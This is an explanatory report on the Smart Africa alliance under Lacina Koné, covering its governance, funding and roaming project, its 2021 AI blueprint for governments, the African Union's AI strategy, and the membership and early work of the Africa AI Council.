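# Smart Africa and its AI agenda under Lacina Koné

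## What Smart Africa is and how it works

Smart Africa, or the Smart Africa Alliance, is an organisation of 42 African states that tries to coordinate digital policy across the continent. Technology companies and international organisations are also members. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, works in Kigali, Rwanda. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs its top body, the Board, and Lacina Koné, an Ivorian telecommunications executive, has been its director general since March 2019. Much of its work concerns broadband, mobile roaming, digital identity, data protection and the training of officials. It also works on artificial intelligence (AI), and it issued guidance for governments in 2021 and set up an advisory body, the Africa AI Council, in 2025.

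The alliance's declared goal is a single digital market by 2030, with data, payments and digital services moving freely across the continent's borders. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information and communications technology (ICT), explained the commercial reason to TechAfrica News, saying that start-ups and other companies bear the burden when countries fail to harmonise their regulations. The African Union (AU), the continent's main intergovernmental body, pursues the same market through its own digital strategy for 2020 to 2030. In October 2026, *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reported from Addis Ababa that African communications ministers wanted faster action on the continent's existing digital commitments.

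### Origins and membership

The Smart Africa alliance grew out of the first Transform Africa Summit, held in Kigali from 28 to 31 October 2013, where seven heads of state adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto. The directory entry *Smart Africa* (2024) lists their countries as Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso. The Manifesto has five principles, and the first puts ICT at the centre of national economic and social development, according to MyJoyOnline. The African Union's heads of state and government endorsed the Manifesto at their assembly on 30 and 31 January 2014.

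Smart Africa took longer to become a working organisation. Rwanda signed an agreement to host the Secretariat in January 2016. Koné dates the start of operations to 2016 in Africa News Agency's *African artificial intelligence must be inclusive and rooted in our realities*, an interview from late 2025. The alliance then had 11 member states. The Borgen Project, an American charity, counted 24 around the summit of May 2019, and *Global Gateway*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave 40 in December 2024. The alliance now has 42 members, about three quarters of the AU's membership. Older totals still circulate. In July 2026, allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026) gave 31.

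The Transform Africa Summit remains the alliance's main public gathering, where presidents and ministers meet companies and donors, and the Secretariat presents new partnerships. The seventh summit in twelve years took place in Conakry, Guinea, in November 2025 and was the first in French-speaking West Africa. A grant agreement with the World Bank requires Smart Africa to convene a committee with the AU and three regional blocs. The committee reviews progress on the AU's digital strategy every year, either at the summit or at another event that all of them attend.

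### Who decides what

The Board sets the political direction. Its members are the heads of state, the AU's commissioner for energy and infrastructure, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms), and representatives of companies and development partners, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release. The Board's decisions are broad mandates. For example, it called for the immediate start of a continental roaming scheme in January 2016 and formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025.

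Below the Board, the Steering Committee turns mandates into a programme. Its members are ICT ministers, international organisations and companies. The African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) describes a session held in Addis Ababa in February 2018, co-chaired by the AU and the ITU. The committee approved the alliance's internal policies and action plans, the May summit, a bulk purchase of submarine-cable and satellite capacity, and a fund for start-ups. Eight governments and seven companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Ericsson, attended.

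Smart Africa deliberately brings companies and governments together. Thelma Quaye, a director at the Secretariat, told the University of Oxford that companies sit with ministers on the Steering Committee and with heads of state on the Board, and also have their own consultative Private Sector Forum. She presents the alliance as a place to balance the interests of large telecoms firms against those of governments. It also seats firms that sell networks beside the ministers who approve network projects. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, joined as a "Platinum member" and as an adviser on ICT.

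The Secretariat does the daily work. Its staff prepare projects, run tenders and negotiate with donors, and the director general signs for the alliance.

### How a project moves from paper to use

The alliance handles most themes through flagship projects, each led by one member state on behalf of the rest. The lead country appears to be decided more by political initiative than by competition, with a head of state taking up a theme and promoting it to his peers. In 2016 Kagame thanked fellow presidents for championing their flagships, and South Africa later led the one on AI. Each project usually begins by producing a blueprint, a guidance document that members may follow or ignore. Under Koné the alliance has produced blueprints on digital identity, start-ups and "smart villages", among others.

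Germany's development agency, GIZ, has worked with the Secretariat for years. According to its April 2025 factsheet, *Smart Africa*, blueprints and pilot projects are then used to test the market, and whatever proves feasible can be extended to several countries. GIZ counts more than 20 joint products. One is Senegal's National Data Strategy, a list of 59 measures that the Senegalese government adopted and launched with help from GIZ and advice from Smart Africa.

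Wider use needs capital, and the Secretariat has turned to commercial finance for it. In an undated tender, Smart Africa sought consultants to prepare special purpose vehicles, companies set up to finance and run a single project. The consultants were to write feasibility reports, make the projects attractive to lenders, and bring investors to a final agreement. A separate committee made up of the Secretariat, member states and the project's other participants would oversee the work.

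The One Africa Network, the alliance's roaming project, is a good test of the method because it is old enough to judge. Roaming is the use of a phone on a foreign operator's network. The foreign operator charges the home operator a wholesale rate, and the home operator charges the customer a retail price on top. In 2015 the heads of state of the regional bloc the East African Community ordered a "One Network Area" with uniform calling rates and practically no roaming charges, according to Communications Africa's *Unifying Africa's connectivity for digital growth*. A few months later, Smart Africa's Board wanted the same for the whole continent. In 2018 the Steering Committee approved a roaming hub and a clearing house, the office through which operators settle what they owe one another. *Smart Africa's One Africa Network (OAN) and Smart Africa Trust Alliance (SATA)* (Koné, 2023) describes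 a network that would let people travel without changing SIM cards and pay less for calls.

In June 2026 officials were still planning the One Africa Network. ECOWAS (2026), the West African regional bloc, reported on a three-day workshop in Lagos with the Secretariat and the region's telecoms regulators, where Quaye explained that the network would link the existing regional schemes and leave them in place. Delegates adopted a roadmap for joining West Africa's roaming arrangements to the continental network. They also agreed to set reference rates, study costs and introduce price caps over time. Because national tariffs differ so much, they endorsed agreements between pairs of regulators as the most practical route for now. They also discussed how to keep traffic between African countries within Africa, since some of it still travels through exchanges outside the continent.

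Some travellers now pay less, mostly because of those smaller arrangements. Togo and Burkina Faso agreed that from 30 May 2025 incoming calls would be free for the first 30 days of a visit, and Ecofin Agency describes the deal as part of a series of similar ones backed by ECOWAS. ITWeb Africa's *SADC countries unite to slash roaming charges* reports that a group of southern African states, including Botswana, Malawi and Zambia, cut charges by between 10% and 98.6%. These are separate regional and bilateral schemes, although Koné lists a free-roaming network among the things Smart Africa has launched. Ten years after the Board's decision, the alliance itself has mainly helped by bringing the schemes' regulators together.

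### Who pays

Member states, companies and foreign donors all support Smart Africa, but the firm figures are for donor funding. The largest on record is a World Bank grant of 15.3 million Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, which GIZ values at $20 million. Koné signed the *Financing Agreement* for the grant on 22 December 2023. Under the same programme, the bank planned a grant of about $6 million for the AU.

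The money pays only for courses for policymakers and regulators, and for managing those courses, until the end of 2028. It cannot pay the salaries of the alliance's officials. The bank required the Secretariat to set up a project team with an accountant, a procurement specialist and an internal auditor, and to submit its work plan and budget for approval every year.

The courses are part of the Smart Africa Digital Academy, which began with about $30,000 and held its first online training in August 2020. With the grant, the academy is meant to reach 30,000 policymakers and decision makers, 40% of them women, according to TechAfrica News (2024). GIZ reported more than 5,000 participants by April 2025, though that total includes entrepreneurs as well as officials.

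Germany's own support runs from June 2024 to May 2027 and covers cross-border digital services, the Secretariat's internal organisation and the search for further partners. GIZ does not state a budget. It lists its project office on the seventh floor of the Kigali building where Smart Africa has the tenth. GIZ says openly that Germany's gains include privileged access to decision-makers and a say in African digital policy. France has given less. AFD, the French development agency, granted €200,000 for work on data protection law.

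Members' own contributions are harder to establish. The EEAS counted more than 50 private-sector members in 2024, and Huawei's "Platinum" title suggests that company membership has tiers, but neither shows how much members pay. The alliance clearly depends on donors for particular programmes, but how much its overall budget depends on them is unknown.

### Legal standing

The AU endorsed Smart Africa in 2014, which gave it political standing but did not make it part of the AU. An AU commissioner sits on Smart Africa's Board, and in 2018 the AU described Smart Africa as an initiative within the AU's programme for infrastructure projects under presidential patronage. The World Bank nonetheless made separate grants to the AU and Smart Africa, and its agreement defines Smart Africa as a multilateral organisation that its members created by a treaty of 10 November 2021.

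For its first eight years, the alliance had a manifesto and a host country agreement but no treaty among its members. Ingabire said it needed a more formal basis because it had gained more states and partners. The treaty, Smart Africa's *Accord établissant l'Alliance Smart Africa* (2021), covers legal status and immunities, membership, organs, members' commitments and the settlement of disputes. It also provides for ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty. Rwanda's parliament has ratified it, and Benin's National Assembly did so on 23 January 2024. Ecofin Agency's *Benin joins Smart Africa Alliance to boost digital transformation* dates Benin's official membership from that vote. The total of 42 counts the states in the alliance, which may not all have ratified the treaty.

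Smart Africa's decisions probably commit its members politically but gain legal force only through national or regional law. Its treaty is in force and binds the states that have ratified it. Its blueprints and frameworks are not binding. AFD, for example, describes the data protection framework it paid for as a guideline from which members can develop their own policies. Board decisions are less clear-cut, since a president who has publicly agreed to something may feel obliged to act on it. But none of the treaty's main headings concerns a power to make rules for members. In the roaming project, the Board made a decision, but phone charges changed only where regulators or regional blocs acted. Even ECOWAS, which has a formal roaming regulation, has found it hard to carry out.

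### Lacina Koné

Smart Africa has so little formal power that it depends heavily on whoever runs its Secretariat. Koné trained as an electronics engineer in the United Arab Emirates, studied further in Britain, and took an MBA at George Washington University in the United States. He worked for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the satellite operator Intelsat. According to *Lacina Koné*, a biography from Japan's development agency, JICA, he advised the president of Côte d'Ivoire on digital transformation and public reform from 2011 to 2019. He also advised the prime minister. At Smart Africa he succeeded Hamadoun Touré, a former head of the ITU. He remains in the post, and allAfrica used that title for him in July 2026 when it announced that he would speak at an AI conference in Accra.

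Membership has risen from 24 to 42 under Koné, and Kagame credited his leadership for the growth in a speech at Conakry published on paulkagame.rw. Koné told Africa News Agency that the alliance's funds had "more than tripled" and that it was coordinating 18 or 19 continental projects. Both figures are Smart Africa's own, and he gave neither a starting sum nor a starting year. The World Bank's $20 million grant makes a large increase believable, since the academy it funds started on $30,000, but the grant covers only one programme over five years. Koné also says that Smart Africa has gone from a consultative body to an operational institution. GhanaWeb's *Africa accelerates plans for a single digital market by 2030* (2025) repeats this almost word for word. The description fits the academy, which has trained thousands of people, much better than it fits the roaming network.

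## The 2021 blueprint on AI for African governments

Smart Africa's fullest advice to governments on AI is the *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021), which explains how to write a national AI strategy. The blueprint came out of the alliance's AI flagship project. Few African governments had a strategy at the time. In an OECD table of African AI strategies, only those of Mauritius and Egypt date from before 2022.

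### Who made it

South Africa started the project. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, chaired the AU in 2020 and called for a common African approach to AI at that year's summit. In the South African Government's *Remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation while encouraging innovation*, a minister recalled this appeal and expected the draft blueprint to go before the AU soon. The International Science Council (2025), a federation of scientific bodies, calls South Africa "instrumental" in the work.

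Three consultants from the German firm GFA Consulting, Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino and Tira Greene, wrote the blueprint, and Germany's development ministry supported the project through GIZ. Eight people edited the text: a South African official, three academics from the University of Johannesburg, two GIZ staff and two from Smart Africa. One of the Smart Africa editors, Olivier Gakwaya, later took part in two other AI strategies. The acknowledgements name only two more governments, Rwanda and Uganda, alongside the AU, the World Bank, Intel, Microsoft and others. A library record credits the blueprint, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*, to two of the editors (Mashishi and Marwala, 2021) and dates it to 10 November 2021, the same day as the alliance's treaty.

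### Lessons from other countries

The advice begins with six lessons from countries that had started earlier. Governments should first decide which national problems AI could help to solve, which vary by country. Denmark was short of workers and wanted automation, while Mauritius hoped to revive its traditional industries. Governments should also balance support for innovation against protection from harm, as Singapore did in 2019 with guidance for companies separate from its national strategy. Sedola and colleagues infer from Canada's experience that involving researchers and companies can matter as much as the plan itself.

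In its other three lessons, the blueprint advises governments to turn their strategy into actions and keep revising it. It also recommends a public debate about the place of AI in society, as Germany intended to hold. Finally, it advises governments to use the strategy to tell citizens and the rest of the world that they have a plan, with the United Arab Emirates as the model.

Most of this evidence concerns countries' plans rather than their results. China is included because its 2017 plan was ambitious and comprehensive. The "Kenyan AI strategy", which supports two of the six lessons, is really a 2019 report by a task force on AI and blockchain. The OECD dates Kenya's national strategy to 2025. The lessons are sensible but were largely untested when the consultants drew them.

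### Five pillars of a national strategy

Sedola and colleagues name five areas, or pillars, that every national strategy should cover, and leave each country to decide the details. They reject a single policy for the whole continent.

The first pillar, human capital, covers people's skills. Primary schools would introduce basic coding, mathematics and logical thinking, and universities would combine AI with subjects such as farming, medicine and economics. A network of African research centres would work on local problems and advise governments. The second pillar, "from lab to market", deals with research that never becomes a product. Governments would set up business incubators near leading universities and fund joint projects between academics and companies. Public agencies could be the first customers.

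Networking covers partnerships between governments, companies and researchers. One measure is "data philanthropy", in which companies share their data for public benefit. Another is to send more African delegates to the international committees that write technical standards.

The blueprint's advice on infrastructure ranges from electricity and broadband to data centres, but its most detailed advice is about data. It recommends that governments treat public data as a shared asset, release it in a form that AI developers can use, and add sources such as satellite images and mobile phone records. Local data matter because an AI system trained on people elsewhere may work badly in Africa, and most existing health care datasets come from a few regions. The last pillar, regulation, includes ethical guidelines and legal reform. Its most definite recommendation is that every country without a data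 protection law adopt one.

The blueprint has a long chapter of examples of how AI can be used. In Rwanda, the start-up Digital Umuganda collects recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda, which developers can use to build voice services for people who cannot read. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, an app that advised farmers when to sow raised average yields by 30%. Other examples have little to do with AI, such as a Nigerian bank's payments by QR code and another's promise to open an account by phone in under five minutes.

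### Law as a last resort

The most debatable advice Sedola and colleagues give in the blueprint is to pass hard laws, which the state enforces, only for specific problems that neither the market nor soft law can solve. Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct and professional guidelines that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce.

The blueprint identifies three areas where binding law is probably unavoidable. The first is copyright and patents, since AI systems are mostly software. The second is a legal regime that promotes investment and the sharing of technology, protects intellectual property and requires accountability. The third is unfair competition, where governments may first have to build the means of enforcement.

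Elsewhere the blueprint favours lighter tools. One is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try a new product on real customers, under supervision and within limits. The regulator learns how the product behaves before deciding on permanent rules, and the company can start without waiting for them. Mauritius had already used sandboxes to carry out its AI strategy. Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI, as Britain did with ten principles for public purchasing.

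This approach is defensible because AI changes faster than parliaments can pass laws, and few legislators anywhere had experience with it in 2021. Standards are also quicker to correct than laws. Sedola and colleagues fear that ill-informed rules would stifle new companies and give politicians a tool to abuse.

But the same chapter contains a warning that too little regulation would destroy trust and leave consumers and citizens unprotected. The three areas for hard law mainly protect those who own, finance or sell technology. They offer a patient misdiagnosed by a biased system little beyond the general word "accountability". Sedola and colleagues describe discrimination in housing, medical care and education, and favour audits, certification and human responsibility for decisions. Under soft law, however, a company can refuse an audit, and a sandbox does not help with a foreign product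 already in use unless its maker agrees to enter.

The clearest inconsistency concerns data protection. Sedola and colleagues call it a priority and a precondition for reducing the risks of AI, and it needs enforceable law, yet they omit it from their three areas. Their theory would be sounder if it applied only to rules about AI as a technology, and if governments already had enforceable laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer rights.

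Sedola and colleagues expected few AI laws over the following few years, and in much of Africa they were right. CNTI's *Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey by a research centre on news and technology, counts 14 countries in the region that adopted AI strategies or policies between January 2022 and June 2025, but finds no AI legislation. The lack of legislation does not show that soft law protected anyone, since governments may have been slow and a strategy is often only a statement of intentions.

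### The roadmap for the continent

Some of the blueprint's proposals require countries to act together. The first is for governments to compare their strategies, learn from one another and set up a body to coordinate AI policy across the region. Smart Africa had already formed a working group for such exchanges, with members from government, industry, universities and civil society.

The second is a shared space for public data, modeled on the European Union's planned common "data spaces". Conferences and workshops would produce a document that defines AI training data as a public asset and sets technical standards for it. Companies that share data could receive tax breaks or certificates. The measures for this data space also include independent councils at national and continental level to advise on ethical AI. That proposal is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would appoint the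 councils or what would happen if governments ignored them.

The third proposal is a federated cloud, in which countries would keep their own computers but link them so that users anywhere on the continent could draw on the combined capacity. Work would start with an inventory of what each country has. Rules of participation would then ensure fair access for universities, companies and public bodies. Sedola and colleagues want Africa to depend less on foreign platforms and already write of "African AI sovereignty", an idea Koné would later take much further.

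### What the blueprint lacks

The blueprint does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, so the omission is understandable, but the advice is now badly dated. Most of the examples are systems that classify or predict, such as an app that identifies a crop disease from a photograph. A government using the blueprint today would find nothing about chatbots that write students' essays or fabricated videos in elections.

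The blueprint also covers a narrow range of risks. It focuses mostly on bias, privacy and lost jobs, and briefly mentions cybercrime, inequality and life-and-death decisions. It omits disinformation, military use, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. It also omits state surveillance, although Sedola and colleagues recommend using phone data to track a population's movements.

The blueprint's most serious gap, already apparent in 2021, is that it has no budget, deadlines or division of duties, even though one of its six lessons is that citizens will see little effect without concrete action. Many recommendations are phrases such as "Establishment of regulatory sandboxes", with no indication of who is responsible. A finance minister could not learn from the blueprint what a national strategy would cost or which measures to fund first.

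The blueprint's figures on jobs and investment are now dated. Sedola and colleagues quote a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs by 2022 while 133 million new ones emerged. The forecast was global and gave no African share, and there is no reliable worldwide count to check it against. In 2023 the Forum instead expected more jobs to disappear than to appear over the next five years. The blueprint also reports that African technology start-ups raised $2.02 billion in 2019, 74% more than in 2018. Funding climbed much higher by 2021, then fell sharply in 2023. These totals cover all technology companies, so they were never good evidence about AI. The blueprint's estimate that governments buy $9 trillion of AI a year was wrong from the start, since that is closer to what governments worldwide spent on all goods and services.

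### Which governments used it

The blueprint's influence is clearest in Ghana. The *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), from the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, cites the blueprint repeatedly and notes that its eight pillars overlap with Smart Africa's. Smart Africa and GIZ supported the strategy, with Gakwaya representing the alliance. The GIZ programme involved, FAIR Forward, had also supplied two of the blueprint's editors, so Ghana received both the advice and people who could help apply it. Nearly two years into the rollout, however, the country was still struggling with implementation and governance, according to Techpoint Africa.

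Ghana has since replaced that strategy with the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from its Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. The new strategy keeps the eight pillars and the references to the blueprint, but its summary no longer lists Smart Africa among the supporters. President John Dramani Mahama launched it in April 2026, Bantu Gazette reported. It has much of what the blueprint lacked, including a fund of 5 billion cedis for the first five years, dated targets and a new authority to carry out the plan. But at least one target seems unrealistic. Ghana aims for computing capacity of 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second by 2027, which would take roughly a million of the leading AI chips of 2023.

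South Africa, which led the project, still has no final AI policy of its own. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, lists the blueprint among the frameworks the department considered. It departs from the blueprint's approach by planning binding requirements, first for unacceptable risks and then for high-risk uses. News24 found that the draft cited several fictitious academic journals, apparently invented by an AI system. On 26 April 2026, 16 days after the draft's release, the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June.

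A new draft of the AI policy is due before the South African cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will follow only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Some legislators may want a law as well. In November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members of parliament were weighing a dedicated AI Act.

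The blueprint's influence beyond these two countries is hard to establish. The OECD's table shows about 15 African countries adopting their first strategy from 2022 onwards, but the timing proves little because governments worldwide were doing the same. Other models were also available. CNTI finds that Nigeria and Zambia drew on UNESCO, the OECD and an American framework for managing AI risks, while Ethiopia and Lesotho aligned themselves with the AU.

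### What passed into the African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is separate from Smart Africa's blueprint and has higher political standing because it represents the AU's whole membership, but it does not bind governments. It mentions the blueprint once, in a list of earlier initiatives, and names Gakwaya among the contributors.

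The AU document also repeats parts of the blueprint without crediting it. A passage on bringing coding, mathematics and robotics into schools is almost identical in both documents. So are sentences on business incubators near universities, the advanced infrastructure that AI requires, and e-learning as a cheap way to reach large numbers of people. The repeated wording shows that the AU's drafters worked with Smart Africa's text, at least on skills, start-ups and infrastructure.

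The AU's strategy differs from the blueprint on risk and regulation, and it addresses the blueprint's warning about under-regulation much better than the blueprint does. It covers generative AI, deepfakes, copyright, autonomous weapons, the misuse of indigenous knowledge, and the energy and water that AI consumes. It also takes a different approach to law, in which governments would first enforce their existing laws on data, consumers and competition, and then look for gaps. New rules would be "risk-based", meaning stricter for more dangerous uses. Independent institutions would enforce standards and offer redress to people harmed by AI, and public registers would show which AI systems are in use. The strategy keeps regulatory sandboxes, but as one tool among many.

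The AU also assigns tasks to its Commission, member states, companies and donors. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin in 2028. Like the blueprint, the strategy has no overall budget, and it leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out to national governments.

### What exists in 2026

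Advisory bodies have progressed further than anything else on the blueprint's roadmap. Smart Africa created a continental one, the Africa AI Council, in 2025. The AU planned its own advisory board by the end of 2026, as well as an ethics board to review proposals for large new AI systems. National councils have had mixed results. South Africa's draft policy included an AI ethics board, which was dropped along with the draft.

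The AU has made progress on common rules for data. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection dates from 2014 and had only 14 signatories when the blueprint appeared. It came into force in June 2023, but only for the states that have ratified it.

The shared data space and the federated cloud do not appear to be running. In 2024 the African Union was still recommending the creation of regional data pools, and it estimated that Africa's data centres met only about 10% of demand. The continent had 15% of the world's people but 1.8% of its large data centres. Linking national computers into one cloud would do little until more countries have capacity to share.

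## The Africa AI Council, its members and its work

The Africa AI Council is an advisory body of 15 ministers, executives and researchers. Smart Africa announced it in February 2025 and named its members that November. The Council did not adopt a work plan until July 2026. Its job is to recommend AI policies for the continent, but governments don't have to follow them.

### From announcement to first meeting

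News reports have used the word "launch" for at least three different steps in the Council's creation. Smart Africa announced the Council, which had no members yet, on 4 February 2025 at a meeting on AI in Rabat, Morocco. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reported that Smart Africa would present all 15 members in Kigali in April, after consultations in Paris and Barcelona. Capital Business (2025) already used "launched" in its headline, *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness*.

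On 3 April 2025, Smart Africa's Steering Committee endorsed the Africa AI Council at a meeting in Kigali. The committee told the Secretariat to consult member states and return with a plan for running the Council, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. The next day, when the Council still had no members, most African governments backed it in a signed declaration, which ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025) counted as the launch.

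The Secretariat was to present its plan at the Transform Africa Summit, which was due in Kigali in July but took place in Conakry in November. In the meantime, Smart Africa invited nominations for the Council and its expert groups, with a deadline of 12 September. Kagame and Koné appeared together at the summit on 12 November, according to a photo caption in Sugira's *One year later, Africa’s AI drive shifts toward execution*. The Board formally established the Council around the same time, and Smart Africa listed the members in an announcement on 18 November, seven months later than first planned.

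The Council held its first meeting on 24 January 2026, going by the date in Algérie Presse Service's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). In the Zimbabwean report *Minister joins Africa Artificial Intelligence powerhouse*, Zhakata (2026) writes that the Council was established in Conakry on 5 January 2026. That must be a mistake, since Smart Africa had published the members' names seven weeks earlier.

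### The Kigali summit and its declaration

The declaration came out of the first Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which works on technology policy, organised the summit with the country's ICT ministry and the World Economic Forum. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* puts attendance at more than 1,000, while Brookings' *AI is not Africa’s savior* puts it at almost 2,000. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that more than 20 African leaders, including the presidents of Rwanda and Togo, saw the declaration presented.

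The full text is in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The signatories are the African Union, Smart Africa and 52 of the continent's 54 UN members, all but Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Support for the declaration was therefore wider than Smart Africa's own membership. But the declaration is a political promise signed by "ministers and officials", and it has no deadlines, penalties or ratification procedure.

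Its commitments cover talent, data, computing, markets, investment and governance, which later became the themes of the Council's Working Groups. Governments promise regional data centres joined by a fast continental network, and affordable computing for universities and start-ups. They also promise shared African datasets, stronger doctoral programmes and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. A separate scientific panel would study AI's risks and its social and economic effects.

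The signatories mention the Council in two sentences. They endorse its creation "under the leadership of the Smart Africa Steering Committee" and recognise its "strategic role" in Africa's place in the world AI economy, but give it no budget or powers.

### The $60 billion fund

The declaration's most widely reported promise is that a "$60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. The fund would pay for infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research.

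The people presenting the fund were more careful. The New Times reported that Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR, spoke of "ambitions to raise" the $60 billion. According to allAfrica, Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, told a panel at the summit that she hoped for a commitment to mobilise resources for computing infrastructure, talent and energy. The declaration names no contributors and sets no date, so the $60 billion is best understood as a target.

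The proposed $60 billion fund is very ambitious. African start-ups had raised a little over $200 million in AI-related funding in two years, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), and the fund would be roughly 300 times as large. Governments are also short of money. Public debt across the continent averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

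In May 2025 a Senegalese official said to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because the fund at least had a cost estimate. In January 2026 News Ghana described the fund as still "largely on paper", with no formula for contributions and no timetable. The same article says the Council is to oversee the fund, but the declaration does not give the Council that task.

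There is no sign that the fund has started since then, and other institutions have gone ahead with their own plans. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 (Cape Argus, 2026). By October the two were starting to implement it (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). He would have had little reason to propose it if the Kigali fund were already investing.

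### Who sits on the Council

Seven members are ICT ministers and eight are independent. Smart Africa's announcement, carried by allAfrica, gave their posts as follows.

| Member | Post in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Ministers** | |
| Sid Ali Zerrouki | Minister of post and telecommunications, Algeria |
| Boukar Michel | Minister of telecommunications and digital economy, Chad |
| William Kabogo | Cabinet secretary for information, communications and digital economy, Kenya |
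| Bosun Tijani | Minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, Nigeria |
| Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and innovation, Rwanda |
| Cina Lawson | Minister of digital economy and transformation, Togo |
| Tatenda Mavetera | Minister of ICT, postal and courier services, Zimbabwe |
| **Independent members** | |
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa, Gates Foundation |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep, an AI company |
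| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa |
| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Akua Gyekye | Head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft |
| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of data science, University of Pretoria, and co-founder of the start-up Lelapa AI |
| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor, Tunisie Haut Débit, a technology news site |
| Alex Okosi | Managing director for Sub-Saharan Africa, Google |

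Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU chose the members together, looking for geographic balance and knowledge of the six themes. Smart Africa counted more than 400 applications from 57 nationalities, but the Algerian ministry said the 15 members were chosen from 226 candidates, 54 of them ministers, according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026). The totals may differ because the call for nominations covered the Working Groups as well as the Council.

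The Council's ministers come from every region of the continent, but none is from South Africa, which led the project behind the 2021 blueprint, or Egypt, which had one of Africa's first AI strategies. Research and African languages are well represented among the eight independent members, but none of them comes from a consumer group, a trade union or a data protection authority.

Smart Africa did not name a chair when it announced the Council's members. Zhakata reports that Kagame is the chair, apparently confusing the Council with the Board.

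The Council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations". It cannot make rules or commit anyone's money. Because it works under the Steering Committee, a proposal that needs the whole alliance's support would probably have to go through that committee and then the Board. Each of the seven ministers can try out the Council's advice more directly in their own country, but most of the alliance's members have no minister on the Council.

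### Suppliers and funders with seats

Four of the eight independent members work for Google, Microsoft, Orange and InstaDeep, which sell AI or the networks and computers it needs. Marivate co-founded an AI company. Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm, raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategic plan, as Benamara reported.

There is a practical case for including companies on the Council. Few African governments have run a large AI system, whereas these companies know what a data centre costs, which skills are scarce and why projects fail. Governments will have to buy much of their equipment from such firms anyway, and a plan that no supplier will carry out is of little use. The companies' influence is also easier to monitor when they hold public seats than when they lobby in private. Company members are a minority, and the Council can only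 advise.

On the other hand, the Council advises on purchases from which its members' employers could profit. Google and Microsoft rent out cloud computing, and could lose business if the Council recommended state-owned data centres or took "Africa-first" buying seriously. Gyekye handles Microsoft's relations with governments. The seats also came at a convenient time for the companies. Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025) reports that Orange, Microsoft and Google all featured in partnerships announced at the Conakry summit. Competitors without a seat, including small African ones, don't have the same access to the Council.

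Ministries and researchers who hope for a funder's grants may be reluctant to contradict it, and the funder can influence the agenda by choosing which preparatory work to pay for.

These are good reasons to consult the companies but weaker reasons to make them members, because a Working Group could question Google's engineers without giving Google a seat. Membership would be easier to defend if everyone on the Council published their interests and stood aside when their employer's products came up. Smart Africa's announcement mentions no such rules.

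### What the Council has done

The January 2026 meeting, held by video, was mostly about procedure. According to the Algerian ministry, members discussed a roadmap and the year's calendar, and considered setting up technical groups.

The council's members first met in person in Barcelona in early March, alongside the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's main trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports that Didier Nkurikiyimfura, the Secretariat's director for AI, spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships. These terms are very general, and the report mentions no decision or document to support them.

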